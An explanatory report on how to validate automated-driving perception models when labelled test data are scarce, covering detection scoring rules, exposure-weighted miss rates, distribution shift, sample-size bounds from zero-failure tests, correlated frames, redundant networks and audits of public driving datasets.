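# Validating driving perception models when representative labelled test data is scarce and conditions shift

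## What a perception test measures and how driving conditions shift

An automated vehicle senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). The perception model is the learned part of the driving system that identifies objects, lanes, free space and signals in the sensor data. Separate software predicts what the objects will do next and plans a path among them. If the perception model misses a pedestrian, the planned path won't account for that person, so a developer has to estimate before release how often this will happen.

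A perception test usually involves running the model on recorded frames, each a single image or lidar sweep, and comparing its output with human labels for the same frames. Whether the resulting error count still holds next winter or in another city depends on which frames the test included and what has changed since they were recorded.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain kinds of road, a region, a range of weather and particular hours of the day. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) take this definition from the industry standard SAE J3016 and warn that an ODD describes the world in human terms, like "rain" or "intersection", while the model receives pixels and point clouds. Nobody can specify rain down to the pixel, so any list of conditions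 is coarse, and two frames that both count as "rain" may have little in common.

### Scoring one frame

For a frame that shows a truck, a cyclist and a pedestrian, the model returns a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the tester discards the boxes below a chosen confidence. Annotators label the same recording by drawing boxes on it. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, note that offline software often does part of this work, with the advantage that it can use later as well as earlier data. They call the resulting labels a reference and keep the term "ground truth" for the world as it was. A reference only has to be closer to the truth than the output of the model under test.

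The next step is to match the model's boxes to the labelled ones. One common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If one of two identical boxes is shifted sideways by a third of its width, they score exactly 0.5, which is also a common threshold for accepting a match. The public driving dataset nuScenes uses distance instead, and accepts a pair only if the boxes' centres are within 2 metres of each other on the ground. When several boxes could match one label, an algorithm can choose the pairing with the smallest total distance.

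A model box that matches a label is a hit (a true positive). A model box with no label is a false alarm, and a label with no model box is a miss. True negatives can't be counted, because an empty stretch of road does not contain any particular number of objects that the model rightly left out. Detection results are therefore given as rates of misses and false alarms, not as a percentage correct.

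These counts depend on the scoring rules, as *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) shows with several awkward cases. If the model finds only the rear end of a long truck, the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes may lie more than 2 metres apart. The frame then scores one miss and one false alarm, although the model has located the part of the truck that a following car needs to avoid. A cyclist hidden behind the truck is a miss if the reference comes from a drone overhead, but is absent from a reference made with the car's own sensors. In the nuScenes tracking challenge, a labelled object must contain at least one lidar or radar point, and objects beyond 40 to 50 metres (depending on class) do not count. A pedestrian whom the model locates perfectly but classifies as a cyclist counts there as an error under both classes.

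Hoss concludes that no one can define hits, misses and false alarms objectively, but a tester can publish the rules used to count them. A miss rate of 2 per cent means little without those rules, and even with them it leaves out any object that neither the sensors nor the annotators could detect.

### What an average leaves out

Papers often report four summary figures. Precision is the share of the model's reported objects that match a label. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the model finds, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages a class's precision over the levels of recall that the model reaches as the confidence threshold varies, then averages the results over the classes. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is used for models that assign a class to every pixel. It is the IoU between the predicted and labelled pixels of each class, averaged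 over the classes.

All four give equal weight, or nearly so, to a distant parked car and a child at the kerb. Suppose a test has 10,000 labelled pedestrians, 50 of whom stand within 20 metres of the car in the dark. If the model misses 150 pedestrians in all, its recall is 98.5 per cent, which sounds fine, but it could still have missed 25 of those 50. Abrecht and colleagues raise the same problem about the composition of the test set. If too many of its objects are large and unobstructed, the mean score is an unreliable guide to performance in the field.

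Some evidence suggests that judging perception models by their effect on planning changes which one looks best. Hoss and colleagues describe a metric, the planning KL divergence, that feeds the model's objects and the reference objects into the same learned planner and measures how much the planner's outputs differ. When researchers applied it to the entries in the nuScenes detection challenge, the ranking differed significantly from the ranking by mAP. The metric depends on the choice of planner, so it measures perception and planning together.

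Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, directly define the few perception failures that are dangerous. One of their example patterns is a missed object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of the frames of a drive. Failure patterns need to account for time. When a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, missing an approaching vehicle for several frames in a row could make the planner start the turn in front of it, while missing it in one frame of a fast stream may have no effect.

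### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Once the tester has fixed what counts as a failure, the quantity to estimate is its rate across the ODD. Split the ODD into conditions c that do not overlap and together cover everything. Then

failure rate = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

where the sum runs over all conditions, P(c) is the exposure, meaning how often condition c occurs, and P(failure | c) is the failure rate within it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use this form for image classifiers in general, and take the weights from what software engineers call the operational profile. Salay and colleagues build the same split into their argument for driving perception, with one bound on how often the model misperceives under a given condition and another on how often the condition occurs.

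Here is the sum for missed pedestrians, with invented figures:

| Condition | Share of pedestrians met | Miss rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 70% | 1% | 0.70 points |
| Day, rain | 15% | 2% | 0.30 points |
| Night, dry | 12% | 4% | 0.48 points |
| Night, rain | 3% | 12% | 0.36 points |
| Whole ODD | 100% | | 1.84% |

Rainy nights account for 3 per cent of the pedestrians and about a fifth of the misses. Exposure in the table is a share of pedestrians because the failure being counted is a missed pedestrian. Using a share of kilometres would give the wrong total if fewer people walk at night.

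Zhao and colleagues show on a toy problem how much the weights can matter. They divided a square of possible inputs into 62,500 cells and estimated the model's error in each. The average error was 0.30 per cent when all cells counted equally and 0.49 per cent when cells were weighted by exposure. The errors clustered along the border between the two classes, where inputs were also most frequent.

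The two factors in the sum differ considerably in how hard they are to estimate. Estimating exposure requires only a record of what the vehicles met, not labels for the model's errors. Hoss and colleagues describe databases that compute how often a scenario occurs from large amounts of randomly collected driving. The collection needs to be random because data saved only when a safety driver took over will overstate how often difficult conditions occur. Some conditions are easy to read from a log. Darkness, for example, can be determined from the time and the vehicle's position. Counting cyclists in unlabelled video is harder because it requires a detector, whose own misses bias the count.

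Estimating P(failure | c) requires a reference to show which outputs were wrong. For cells with no labelled data, Zhao and colleagues determine the right answer by a vote among the model's own predictions in the cell, which assumes that the model is mostly right there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the model fails badly, and those are the cells a safety engineer most wants to know about. They also treat all the exposures and failure rates as independent when combining their uncertainties, which they say is hard to justify in practice.

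The sum is also limited because it counts every failure equally. Abrecht and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually define risk as exposure times severity, so a tester has to either weight each failure by the harm it could cause or define "failure" narrowly enough that every instance matters.

### Two meanings of "representative"

Developers often claim that their test set is representative, but the word has at least two conflicting meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, draw on the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller, who found six uses of the term around 1980. Two matter most for testing. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it can simply include some examples from every group, in whatever proportion is convenient. *Representativeness in Statistics,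 Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) finds much the same ambiguity in machine learning, between data that match the proportions of a target population and data that support accurate prediction for all relevant groups.

If a developer can afford to label 1,000 pedestrians from the ODD in the table, a miniature will contain about 700 from dry days and 30 from rainy nights. Its raw miss rate estimates the ODD's 1.84 per cent without weighting, but its rainy-night figure is based on only three or four misses. It will probably not include a pedestrian in a wheelchair on a rainy night. A coverage sample with 250 pedestrians from each condition yields about 30 misses on rainy nights, which is enough to learn something from. But its raw miss rate of 4.75 per cent overstates the ODD's, because real roads do not have equal numbers of pedestrians in each condition.

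Reweighting corrects this. Multiplying the miss rate in each condition by that condition's exposure and adding the results brings 4.75 back to 1.84. Survey researchers have long done the same. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts in the United States that deliberately oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the answers to match the population. A test set built for coverage, combined with good exposure figures, therefore gives both the overall rate and the rates for rare conditions, so it looks like the better choice for a safety test.

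It has two weak points. The first is the number of conditions. Four kinds of weather, three of light, five of road and ten of object make 600 combinations, and most of them will have little or no data. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe the same problem in an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The researchers could balance one attribute at a time but ran short of pictures when they combined two. The second weak point is the reliance on exposure figures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that, for datasets in general, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. A miniature has the same problem, since showing that it matches the road also requires knowing that distribution.

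### How the road departs from the test

So far, this section has assumed that driving conditions do not change. A distribution shift is any difference between the source data, on which the developer trained and tested the model, and the target data the model receives in use. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) sorts such shifts into covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, and each affects the weighted sum differently.

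Covariate shift changes how often inputs occur while the right label for each input stays the same. Diet and colleagues give the example of a model trained in a city centre and then used on mountain roads. A simpler example is a taxi service that extends its hours into the night. Suppose 56 per cent of the pedestrians it meets are now on dry days, 14 per cent on rainy days, 24 per cent on dry nights and 6 per cent on rainy nights. The miss rate in the table then rises from 1.84 to 2.52 per cent, although the model is unchanged. The developer can calculate the new figure from the old labels, provided the miss rate within each condition stays the same. If the new night routes are unlit and the old ones had street lamps, "night, dry" now covers a harder set of frames and its 4 per cent miss rate is out of date.

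With label shift, the mix of classes changes while each class looks as it did before. Suppose a city builds cycle lanes and the number of cyclists passing a car rises from 10 to 100 an hour. A model with a recall of 90 per cent used to find 9 of them an hour and now finds 90. If it also raises a constant 10 false cyclist alarms an hour, from signposts for example, its precision rises from 47 to 90 per cent, even though it now misses 10 cyclists an hour instead of 1. Recall measured on one mix applies to another much better than precision does, provided the new cyclists look like the old ones.

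Concept shift is a change in which label is correct. In the United States, flashing red lamps on a stopped school bus mean that other traffic must stop. A model trained on data from a country where flashing lamps on a bus are only a warning has learned the wrong class for that signal, and its old test labels are wrong in the same way. Reweighting cannot fix this, so someone has to relabel the data. Diet and colleagues list traffic signs, vehicle types, and emergency and attention signals among the things that differ by region. A change in the developer's labelling policy has the same effect, even within one country.

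Real changes seldom fit only one type of shift. Diet and colleagues classify a change in weather as mainly covariate shift and a change of dataset as mainly label shift, and they place unusual "corner cases" under all three types.

Exposure figures cannot reveal the effect of a new sensor. When a manufacturer replaces a camera, the roads, weather and pedestrians are the same as before, so no P(c) changes. But every image now has slightly different pixels, so P(failure | c) may change in all conditions at once. Abrecht and colleagues name a different camera and different image processing as sources of such a mismatch. Similar changes happen more slowly with the seasons, as lenses and sensors age, and as people change what they wear and ride.

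Some conditions are missing from the source data altogether. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack because nobody foresaw them. A detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. Even if the box is in the right place, the prediction software may then predict a walking pace for something several times as fast. Reweighting the test results cannot correct for this, because there is no measured failure rate for scooters to weight. Their exposure is also hard to find, since logs that use the old classes record scooter riders as pedestrians until someone adds a class for them.

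## Statistical theory: how many labelled frames a direct test would need

To measure a miss rate for electric scooters, a developer needs labelled examples of electric scooters, and the same is true for every other object and condition in the ODD. The number of examples needed depends mainly on how low a miss rate the developer wants to prove.

### A test without a single miss

Take a developer who wants to show that a model misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. Annotators label N pedestrians, each drawn independently from the ODD, and the model finds them all. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − p)^N. Once that chance is down to 5 per cent, the developer can claim a miss rate below p with 95 per cent confidence, since a model with a miss rate of p or worse would pass at most one such test in twenty. For a confidence level of 1 − α, the condition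 is

(1 − p)^N ≤ α, or very nearly N ≥ −ln(α) / p when p is small.

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(α) is 2.996, so N is about 3/p. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, a model would have to detect every one of about 3,000 pedestrians in the test.

If the model misses one pedestrian, 3,000 are no longer enough. The chance of at most one miss is (1 − p)^N + N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1), which drops to 5 per cent at about 4,740 pedestrians. Allowing two misses requires about 6,300. The developer has to choose the permitted number of misses before the test. Labelling another batch after every miss until the model passes gives a bad model several chances, so the test no longer provides 95 per cent confidence.

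Even a good model will often fail the clean test. A model with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of detecting all 3,000 pedestrians. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) calculated that a test at 95 per cent confidence needs 19,439 samples for a model this good to pass four times out of five. That is more than six times the minimum.

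These numbers apply separately to each condition the developer wants to make a claim about. If 3 per cent of pedestrians appear on rainy nights, a random sample needs about 100,000 labelled pedestrians to include 3,000 from rainy nights, although better sampling designs can reduce that total. The labels also have to be accurate, because when the target error rate is 1 in 1,000, a few wrong labels can change the result.

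### Twenty frames of the same pedestrian

The bound is on the number of independent pedestrians, but developers usually count frames. A car that passes a pedestrian records the person in many frames, wearing the same coat under the same street lamp, so a model that misses them in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an estimate. For m frames of each pedestrian and a correlation of ρ between the misses in any two of them,

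design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

When misses are rare, the correlation ρ is roughly the chance that the model misses a pedestrian in one frame, given that it missed them in another. With 20 frames per pedestrian and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1. A test set of 3,000 pedestrians then contains 60,000 labelled frames, but its effective sample size is 60,000 / 18.1, or about 3,300. Compared with labelling one frame per pedestrian, this takes twenty times as many labels and adds about as much information as 300 extra pedestrians would. The effective sample size would be about 5,700 at a correlation of 0.5 and 20,700 at 0.1.

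The correlation of 0.9 is an invented figure, and a real one is hard to get because a test with no misses provides no information about how misses cluster. The developer has to estimate it from an older model or from conditions in which the current model does badly. The design effect is also only an approximation here, because it corrects a variance, whereas the zero-failure bound depends on the probability of seeing no misses.

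Different pedestrians on one drive are not fully independent either, since they share conditions such as a dirty lens or a low sun. If the 3,000 pedestrians come from 100 drives, with 30 on each and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the design effect is 2.45 and they are equivalent to about 1,200 independent pedestrians. Adding a hundred drives would make the estimate more precise than adding a hundred frames of each pedestrian already in the set.

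### From road deaths to trillions of frames

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is an arbitrary target. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) started instead from a German government ethics committee's demand that automated driving do less harm than human driving. They used road deaths to calculate how many labelled frames it would take to prove this directly for perception, and what the labelling would cost.

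| Step | Best case | Worst case | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | German traffic data for 2019; the worst case adds an ad hoc factor of 10 |
| One labelled frame every 10 m or 1 m | 25 billion frames | 2.5 trillion frames | Ad hoc |
| Times 2.99 or 9.21 for statistical evidence | 75 billion | 23 trillion | Zero-failure bound at 95% or 99.99% confidence |
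| Times 10 or 100 for greater safety than human drivers | 750 billion | 2,300 trillion | Ad hoc |
| Times 2 or 10 because perception may use only part of the permitted risk | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | Ad hoc |
| Times €0.775 or €22.50 per frame | €1.16 trillion | €518,000 trillion | Cited labelling times, the 2019 minimum wage and ad hoc limits |

The top row is based on 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, or one death per 250 million kilometres. The authors added the factor of 10 because human drivers do not cause every road death and one accident can kill several people, so the distance per fatal accident that a driver causes must be longer.

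They space the frames apart to roughly account for correlation. They reason that two frames less than a metre apart contain nearly the same information, while little correlation remains after 10 metres. That distance may be too short for a pedestrian whom the car can see from 60 metres away. They also keep frames that look empty, because past crashes involving driver-assistance systems have started in situations that people considered harmless.

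The last row is based on 5 to 90 minutes of human labelling per frame and wages of €9.19 to €15 an hour. Gottschalk and colleagues mistakenly give the worst case as 51,800 trillion euros in their text, but their table and the multiplication both give 518,000 trillion. The best case is about a third of Germany's 2019 gross domestic product of 3.5 trillion euros.

The worst-case total is about 15,000 times the best-case total. The choice of confidence level accounts for a factor of 3, and the ad hoc choices account for the remaining factor of 5,000. The paper calls for more research and public debate on how much safer than human drivers a car should be and how much of the permitted risk should go to perception. Even if a regulator asked only for parity with human drivers and let perception use the whole risk budget, the best case would still require 75 billion frames, at a cost of about €58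 billion.

If labels cost a tenth of a cent per frame, labelling the best case would cost €1.5 billion. A large company could pay that, but its cars would still have to drive 15 billion kilometres to record the frames. Counting injuries instead of deaths reduces the number of frames needed roughly a hundredfold, because injuries are that much more common.

### The same bound in miles

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined for the American research institute RAND whether test driving could demonstrate the reliability of autonomous vehicles. They counted deaths, injuries and crashes, which are outcomes of the whole vehicle and require no labelled frames. They again used the zero-failure bound, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of failure-free miles needed, C is the confidence and R is the chance of driving a mile without a failure.

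American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years. The German calculation requires 750 million kilometres to show parity, which agrees with this result because the American death rate per kilometre was 1.7 times the German one.

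A test needs far more miles if the vehicles sometimes kill someone. To estimate a death rate to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, a tester has to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Any rare failure has to be observed 96 times for the same precision, so estimating a pedestrian miss rate of about 1 in 1,000 takes 96,000 independent pedestrians. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that vehicles are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, if they really are. The human death rate would have changed by the time anyone had driven that far. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

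Direct testing is feasible for less severe events. Demonstrating the human rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, takes only 3.9 million miles without an injury, and demonstrating the rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million without a crash. A bigger fleet also shortens the test, and 2,500 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six months. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that road testing supports a reliability claim only if every mile used the same version of the software, so a developer who retrains the perception model every month has to restart the count each time.

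Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this scarcity of informative events hampers development as well as validation. They use "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are so rare, among so many possible driving situations, that most data contain almost no information about them. They support their argument with a theorem about training. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters using a gradient, an estimate of how each parameter should change, calculated by averaging over a batch of data. If ordinary driving contributes nothing to that average, the developer can compute it from the dangerous events alone, which reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 10^r, where r measures how rare the events are. For events that make up one millionth of the data, r is 6, so the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

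The theorem also requires that the size of the gradient be unrelated to whether an event is dangerous. Liu and Feng say that this is most plausible at the start of training and that they assume it to keep the analysis clean. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but because they define rarity as a logarithm, this is the same growth as the 3/p of the zero-failure bound. An event that is 10 times rarer requires 10 times as much data.

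In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng say that safety-critical data for perception are often outnumbered by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing a training set cope with less than a thousand to one. Dangerous runs of misses are even rarer than single misses. Testers can sample mostly dangerous situations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but Liu and Feng warn that the variance of such corrections can grow exponentially with the number of variables in a scene, which is why most methods of this kind handle only short scenarios with a few moving objects.

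### Splitting the risk into parts

The calculation from road deaths treats each stretch of road as a trial that either ends in a death or does not, so it ignores the misses that kill nobody, which are most of them. A developer who knows how often a miss leads to a crash would do better to count misses, which are far more common, and calculate the crash rate from them.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues show how with a deliberately simple example. A car drives at a constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes lie. In every frame the perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object, and the car brakes once that estimate falls below a set threshold. It hits the object if every estimate stays too high until the car can no longer stop. Then

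collisions per km = obstacles per km × P(collision | obstacle).

If road statistics show fewer than 1 object per 100 kilometres, and tests show that perception fails for fewer than 1 object in 1,000, the car will have fewer than 1 collision per 100,000 kilometres. The chances of error add up, so two claims at 95 per cent confidence support a conclusion at 90 per cent.

For a target ten times stricter, 1 collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues require both factors to be below 1 in 1,000. If the true values are half that, 15,922 test approaches to an obstacle and about 26,500 kilometres of road survey are enough to show this with 90 per cent confidence, with an 80 per cent chance of success on each part. Showing that the target is met by driving alone would take 2.3 million kilometres without a collision, nearly ninety times the length of the survey.

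The car has several frames in which to notice each obstacle, and the estimated collision risk depends heavily on how a developer combines them. If perception fails in 10 per cent of frames and ten frames are available for braking, independent errors would give one collision in 10 billion obstacles. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead assume the worst case, in which perception fails in all ten frames or in none, so the chance of a collision is 10 per cent. To prove a system unsafe, they make the opposite assumption. This approach is sound, and it means their saving does not depend on a guess about correlation.

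Their saving also assumes that the brakes always work, the road surface never changes, obstacles stay still, and needless braking does no harm. The obstacles in the perception test must be a random sample of those on the road. This is hard to achieve in the laboratory experiments that the authors suggest as one source of data, since a detector that always finds a cardboard box may overlook a strip of tyre tread. Whoever surveys the road must also notice the objects that the detector would miss. The authors call the model greatly simplified and add that, with a black-box system, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a "perfect storm" of unlucky conditions.

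How much testing a developer saves depends on how rare the other factor is. In *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF is mean time between failures, here collisions), Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) multiply the rate of severe perception misses by the share of time that a car spends in situations where such a miss would cause a crash. They estimate that share at about a fifth from 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways. Human drivers have a serious accident about once in 100,000 hours, so a car that matches them can have no more than 5 severe misses in that time. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes 60,000 hours of labelled driving without a severe miss, compared with 300,000 hours of driving without a collision. The split therefore cuts the driving by a factor of five but requires a lot of labelling. The saving was much larger in the road survey because obstacles were so rare.

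Oboril and colleagues also used their calculation to estimate a collision rate from measured errors, using a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. They tested PointPillars, an object detector for lidar, on 25,200 frames, or 1.4 hours of driving. It made three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. The paper gives the resulting rate as 12.1 errors per second, but 17 frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 per hour. Only the hourly figure fits their final result of one collision every 1,523 seconds, or about 25 minutes, since 12.1 errors per second would imply more than two collisions per second.

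Oboril and colleagues treat every frame as a new situation, which they acknowledge is a weakness. The 17 frames are correlated and come from only three misses. Counting those as three events would raise the time between collisions from 25 minutes to about 2.4 hours. Three events are still too few for a precise estimate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.4 to 6.3 misses an hour. The authors chose an academic detector with a recall of around 90 per cent, used a dataset that does not represent motorways, and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. They meant their estimate as an illustration, and it is not evidence about commercial cars.

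They also multiply the two factors as if these were independent, which is a more lasting problem. A detector may do worst in the spray behind a lorry on a wet motorway, which is also where traffic brakes suddenly. If misses are three times as common in dangerous situations as on average, the crash rate is three times what the product gives. A developer can avoid this error by measuring the miss rate in dangerous situations, but must first find and label enough of them.

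### Two networks instead of one

Engineers often install two of a part when they cannot prove that one is reliable enough. If either of two neural networks can trigger the brakes on its own, the car misses an object only when both networks miss it. If their errors are independent and each misses 1 object in 1,000, both will miss the same object 1 time in a million, so the developer only has to test that each network meets the 1 in 1,000 rate. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent networks would cut their best case from 1.5 trillion frames to 52.2 million, and three would cut it to 1.54 million, which a developer could afford to label.

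Errors that are even slightly correlated spoil this. When two networks each have a miss rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is approximately

ρ × p + p².

If p is 1 in 1,000 and ρ is only 0.01, both networks miss the same 11 objects in a million, instead of the 1 they would both miss if ρ were 0. If ρ is 0.6, they both miss about 600 in a million, so the second network removes only 40 per cent of the first network's misses. In the calculation from road deaths, a ρ of 0.01 raises the best case from 52.2 million frames to 36.9 billion.

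Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation in small image classifiers, using handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and tiny pictures of animals and vehicles from CIFAR10. Two networks with the same training data, architecture and method of setting initial weights had error correlations of 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 on the pictures. Giving the two networks different data, architectures and initial weights lowered the correlations only to 0.58 and 0.65. Almost all the reduction came from the separate training data.

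Each of the separated networks was wrong on about 10 per cent of the letters. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 1 letter in 100. With a correlation of 0.58, the figure is more than 6 in 100, because some letters are hard to read and both networks tend to get them wrong.

Adding a training penalty when two networks made the same mistakes brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from over 91 to roughly 72 per cent. A milder penalty, which left the correlation around 0.5, improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. The networks came closer to independence on 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional handwritten digits, where five networks each saw a digit from a different angle. Their average correlation was about 0.25, although the individual networks were much less accurate. Even the lowest correlation in these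 experiments would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of 10.

These are toy datasets. None of the networks was detecting pedestrians, and five views of a digit are a weak substitute for a camera, a lidar and a radar. Gottschalk and colleagues say their findings do not carry over directly to physically different sensors. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect such sensors to do better, because a change in light alters every camera image but should not affect lidar. They expect the remaining noise in the two sensors to be almost unrelated once the weather and scene layout are given. But the weather and the scene are common causes of error. Fog affects both sensors, and neither can detect a child behind a parked van. There are therefore no grounds for assuming either 0.6 or zero for a real car.

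Measuring the correlation between the two networks on the road does not reduce the number of labelled frames needed. The full reduction requires a correlation about as small as each network's miss rate, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a correlation this small takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly.

### Evidence from before the test

The zero-failure bound assumes no knowledge of the system before testing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that a good design can justify strong expectations of safety before road testing begins. They combine this prior knowledge with evidence from road miles, using a conservative form of Bayesian inference meant to avoid optimistic bias. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that this approach could reduce the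 required testing to a feasible level for a developer with fairly high prior confidence.

The result then depends on where the prior confidence comes from. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives verified properties of the machine-learning algorithms and verification results for the safety subsystems as examples. For a perception model, most of the prior evidence would be earlier test results on labelled frames. If those frames were unrepresentative, the prior has the same fault, and the smaller road test that follows is less likely to expose it.

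### When the road differs from the test

Every calculation so far has treated the test as a random sample of future driving. In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini says the RAND inference holds if neither the system nor the way people use it changes, including the environment and the pattern of driving. He agrees with RAND that a developer whose only evidence is accident-free driving has to wait a long time before claiming an acceptable level of safety.

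*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites a paper co-written by Povyakalo that derives a conservative bound for systems that meet conditions at different frequencies in testing and in operation. A simple version follows from writing the overall miss rate as the sum of the miss rates in each condition, weighted by how common each condition is. If no condition is more than w times as common on the road as in the test, and the miss rate within each condition stays the same, the miss rate on the road is at most w times the miss rate in the test.

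If a taxi service tested its model with 15 per cent of pedestrians appearing at night and then extends its hours until 30 per cent do, w is 2. The 3,000 pedestrians without a miss that supported a claim of 1 in 1,000 now support only 2 in 1,000, and the developer needs 6,000 to restore the original claim. A moderate change in exposure therefore requires a moderate increase in test data, provided that someone has measured the change.

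If the test left out a condition, no number of labelled frames from other conditions is enough. For example, if the developer recorded all the pedestrians between May and September, people walking in snow are infinitely more common on the road in January than in the test, and adding three million more summer pedestrians would not change that. The bound also fails after a change of camera, which can alter the miss rate within every condition.

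## Audits of driving datasets: what the labels cover and how often they are wrong

The sample sizes in the last section are based on the assumptions that every label is correct and that the test set is a random sample of driving. Car makers keep their test sets private, but several groups have checked these assumptions on the public datasets that researchers use to compare perception models.

### What the public datasets contain

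*Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, 2023) compares six advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) datasets that pair camera images with lidar. The table gives its figures, and adds rows for Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas from *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving* (Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues, 2019), a paper by engineers at the car-parts supplier Valeo. The Cityscapes class count is from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026).

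| Dataset | Size | Roads and conditions | Classes | Pedestrians / vehicles labelled beyond 93 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | 15,000 images, 200,000 boxes | City; day; sun or cloud | 8 | 0 / 0 |
| Cityscapes (2016) | 5,000 images | Germany | 8 | Not counted |
| Mapillary Vistas (2017) | 25,000 images | Six continents | 100 | Not counted |
| Waymo Open (2019) | 1 million images, 12 million boxes | City; day and night; varied weather | 4 | 0 / 0 |
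| Lyft Level 5 (2019) | 323,000 images, 1.3 million boxes | City; day; varied weather | 9 | 55 / 1,574 |
| nuScenes (2020) | 1.4 million images, 1.4 million boxes | City; varied conditions | 23 | 6 / 2,464 |
| A2D2 (2020) | Not stated | City, country roads, motorways; day; varied weather | 14 | 0 / 4 |
| ONCE (2021) | 7 million images, 417,000 boxes | City, country roads, motorways; day and night; varied weather | 5 | 0 / 0 |

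Diviš and colleagues left out BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, because they needed distances and it has no lidar data. Newer datasets often serve particular uses. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) mention datasets for heavy lorries and for slow unmanned vehicles, and one called DriveLMM-o1 whose labels include the reasoning behind a driving decision.

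The table has no column for the share of night driving because the comparison lists each condition only as present or absent. A dataset with very few night frames can still be listed as "day and night". Even an exact share would not show how much real-world driving happens at night, because developers choose what to record.

According to Uřičář and colleagues, a company typically lists the countries, weather conditions and objects to cover, then records video and picks frames from it without systematic sampling. Abbaspour and colleagues, at the chip maker Qualcomm, describe a more recent practice in which planners choose routes that fill gaps in the list with as little driving as possible, and vehicles already in use send back recordings in which the model seems to have made a mistake. These methods are sensible for training, but they make difficult conditions more common in the data than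 on the road. A miss rate measured on such a dataset therefore needs reweighting by how often each condition occurs on the road, and those frequencies have to come from another source.

### Objects too far away to label

A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 130 kilometres an hour takes 93 metres to stop. Diviš and colleagues used this as the distance at which a motorway system has to detect a stationary obstacle. The figure is lenient because it assumes that the brakes act instantly, and a one-second delay would add 36 metres.

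Of the roughly 791,000 labelled pedestrians examined in the six datasets, 61 were more than 93 metres away. Even if a model detected all 61, this would show only that its miss rate beyond that distance was below about 5 per cent. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, but a driver whose car has broken down may well be standing on one. Vehicles at that range are more numerous, at about 4,000, nearly all of them in nuScenes and Lyft Level 5.

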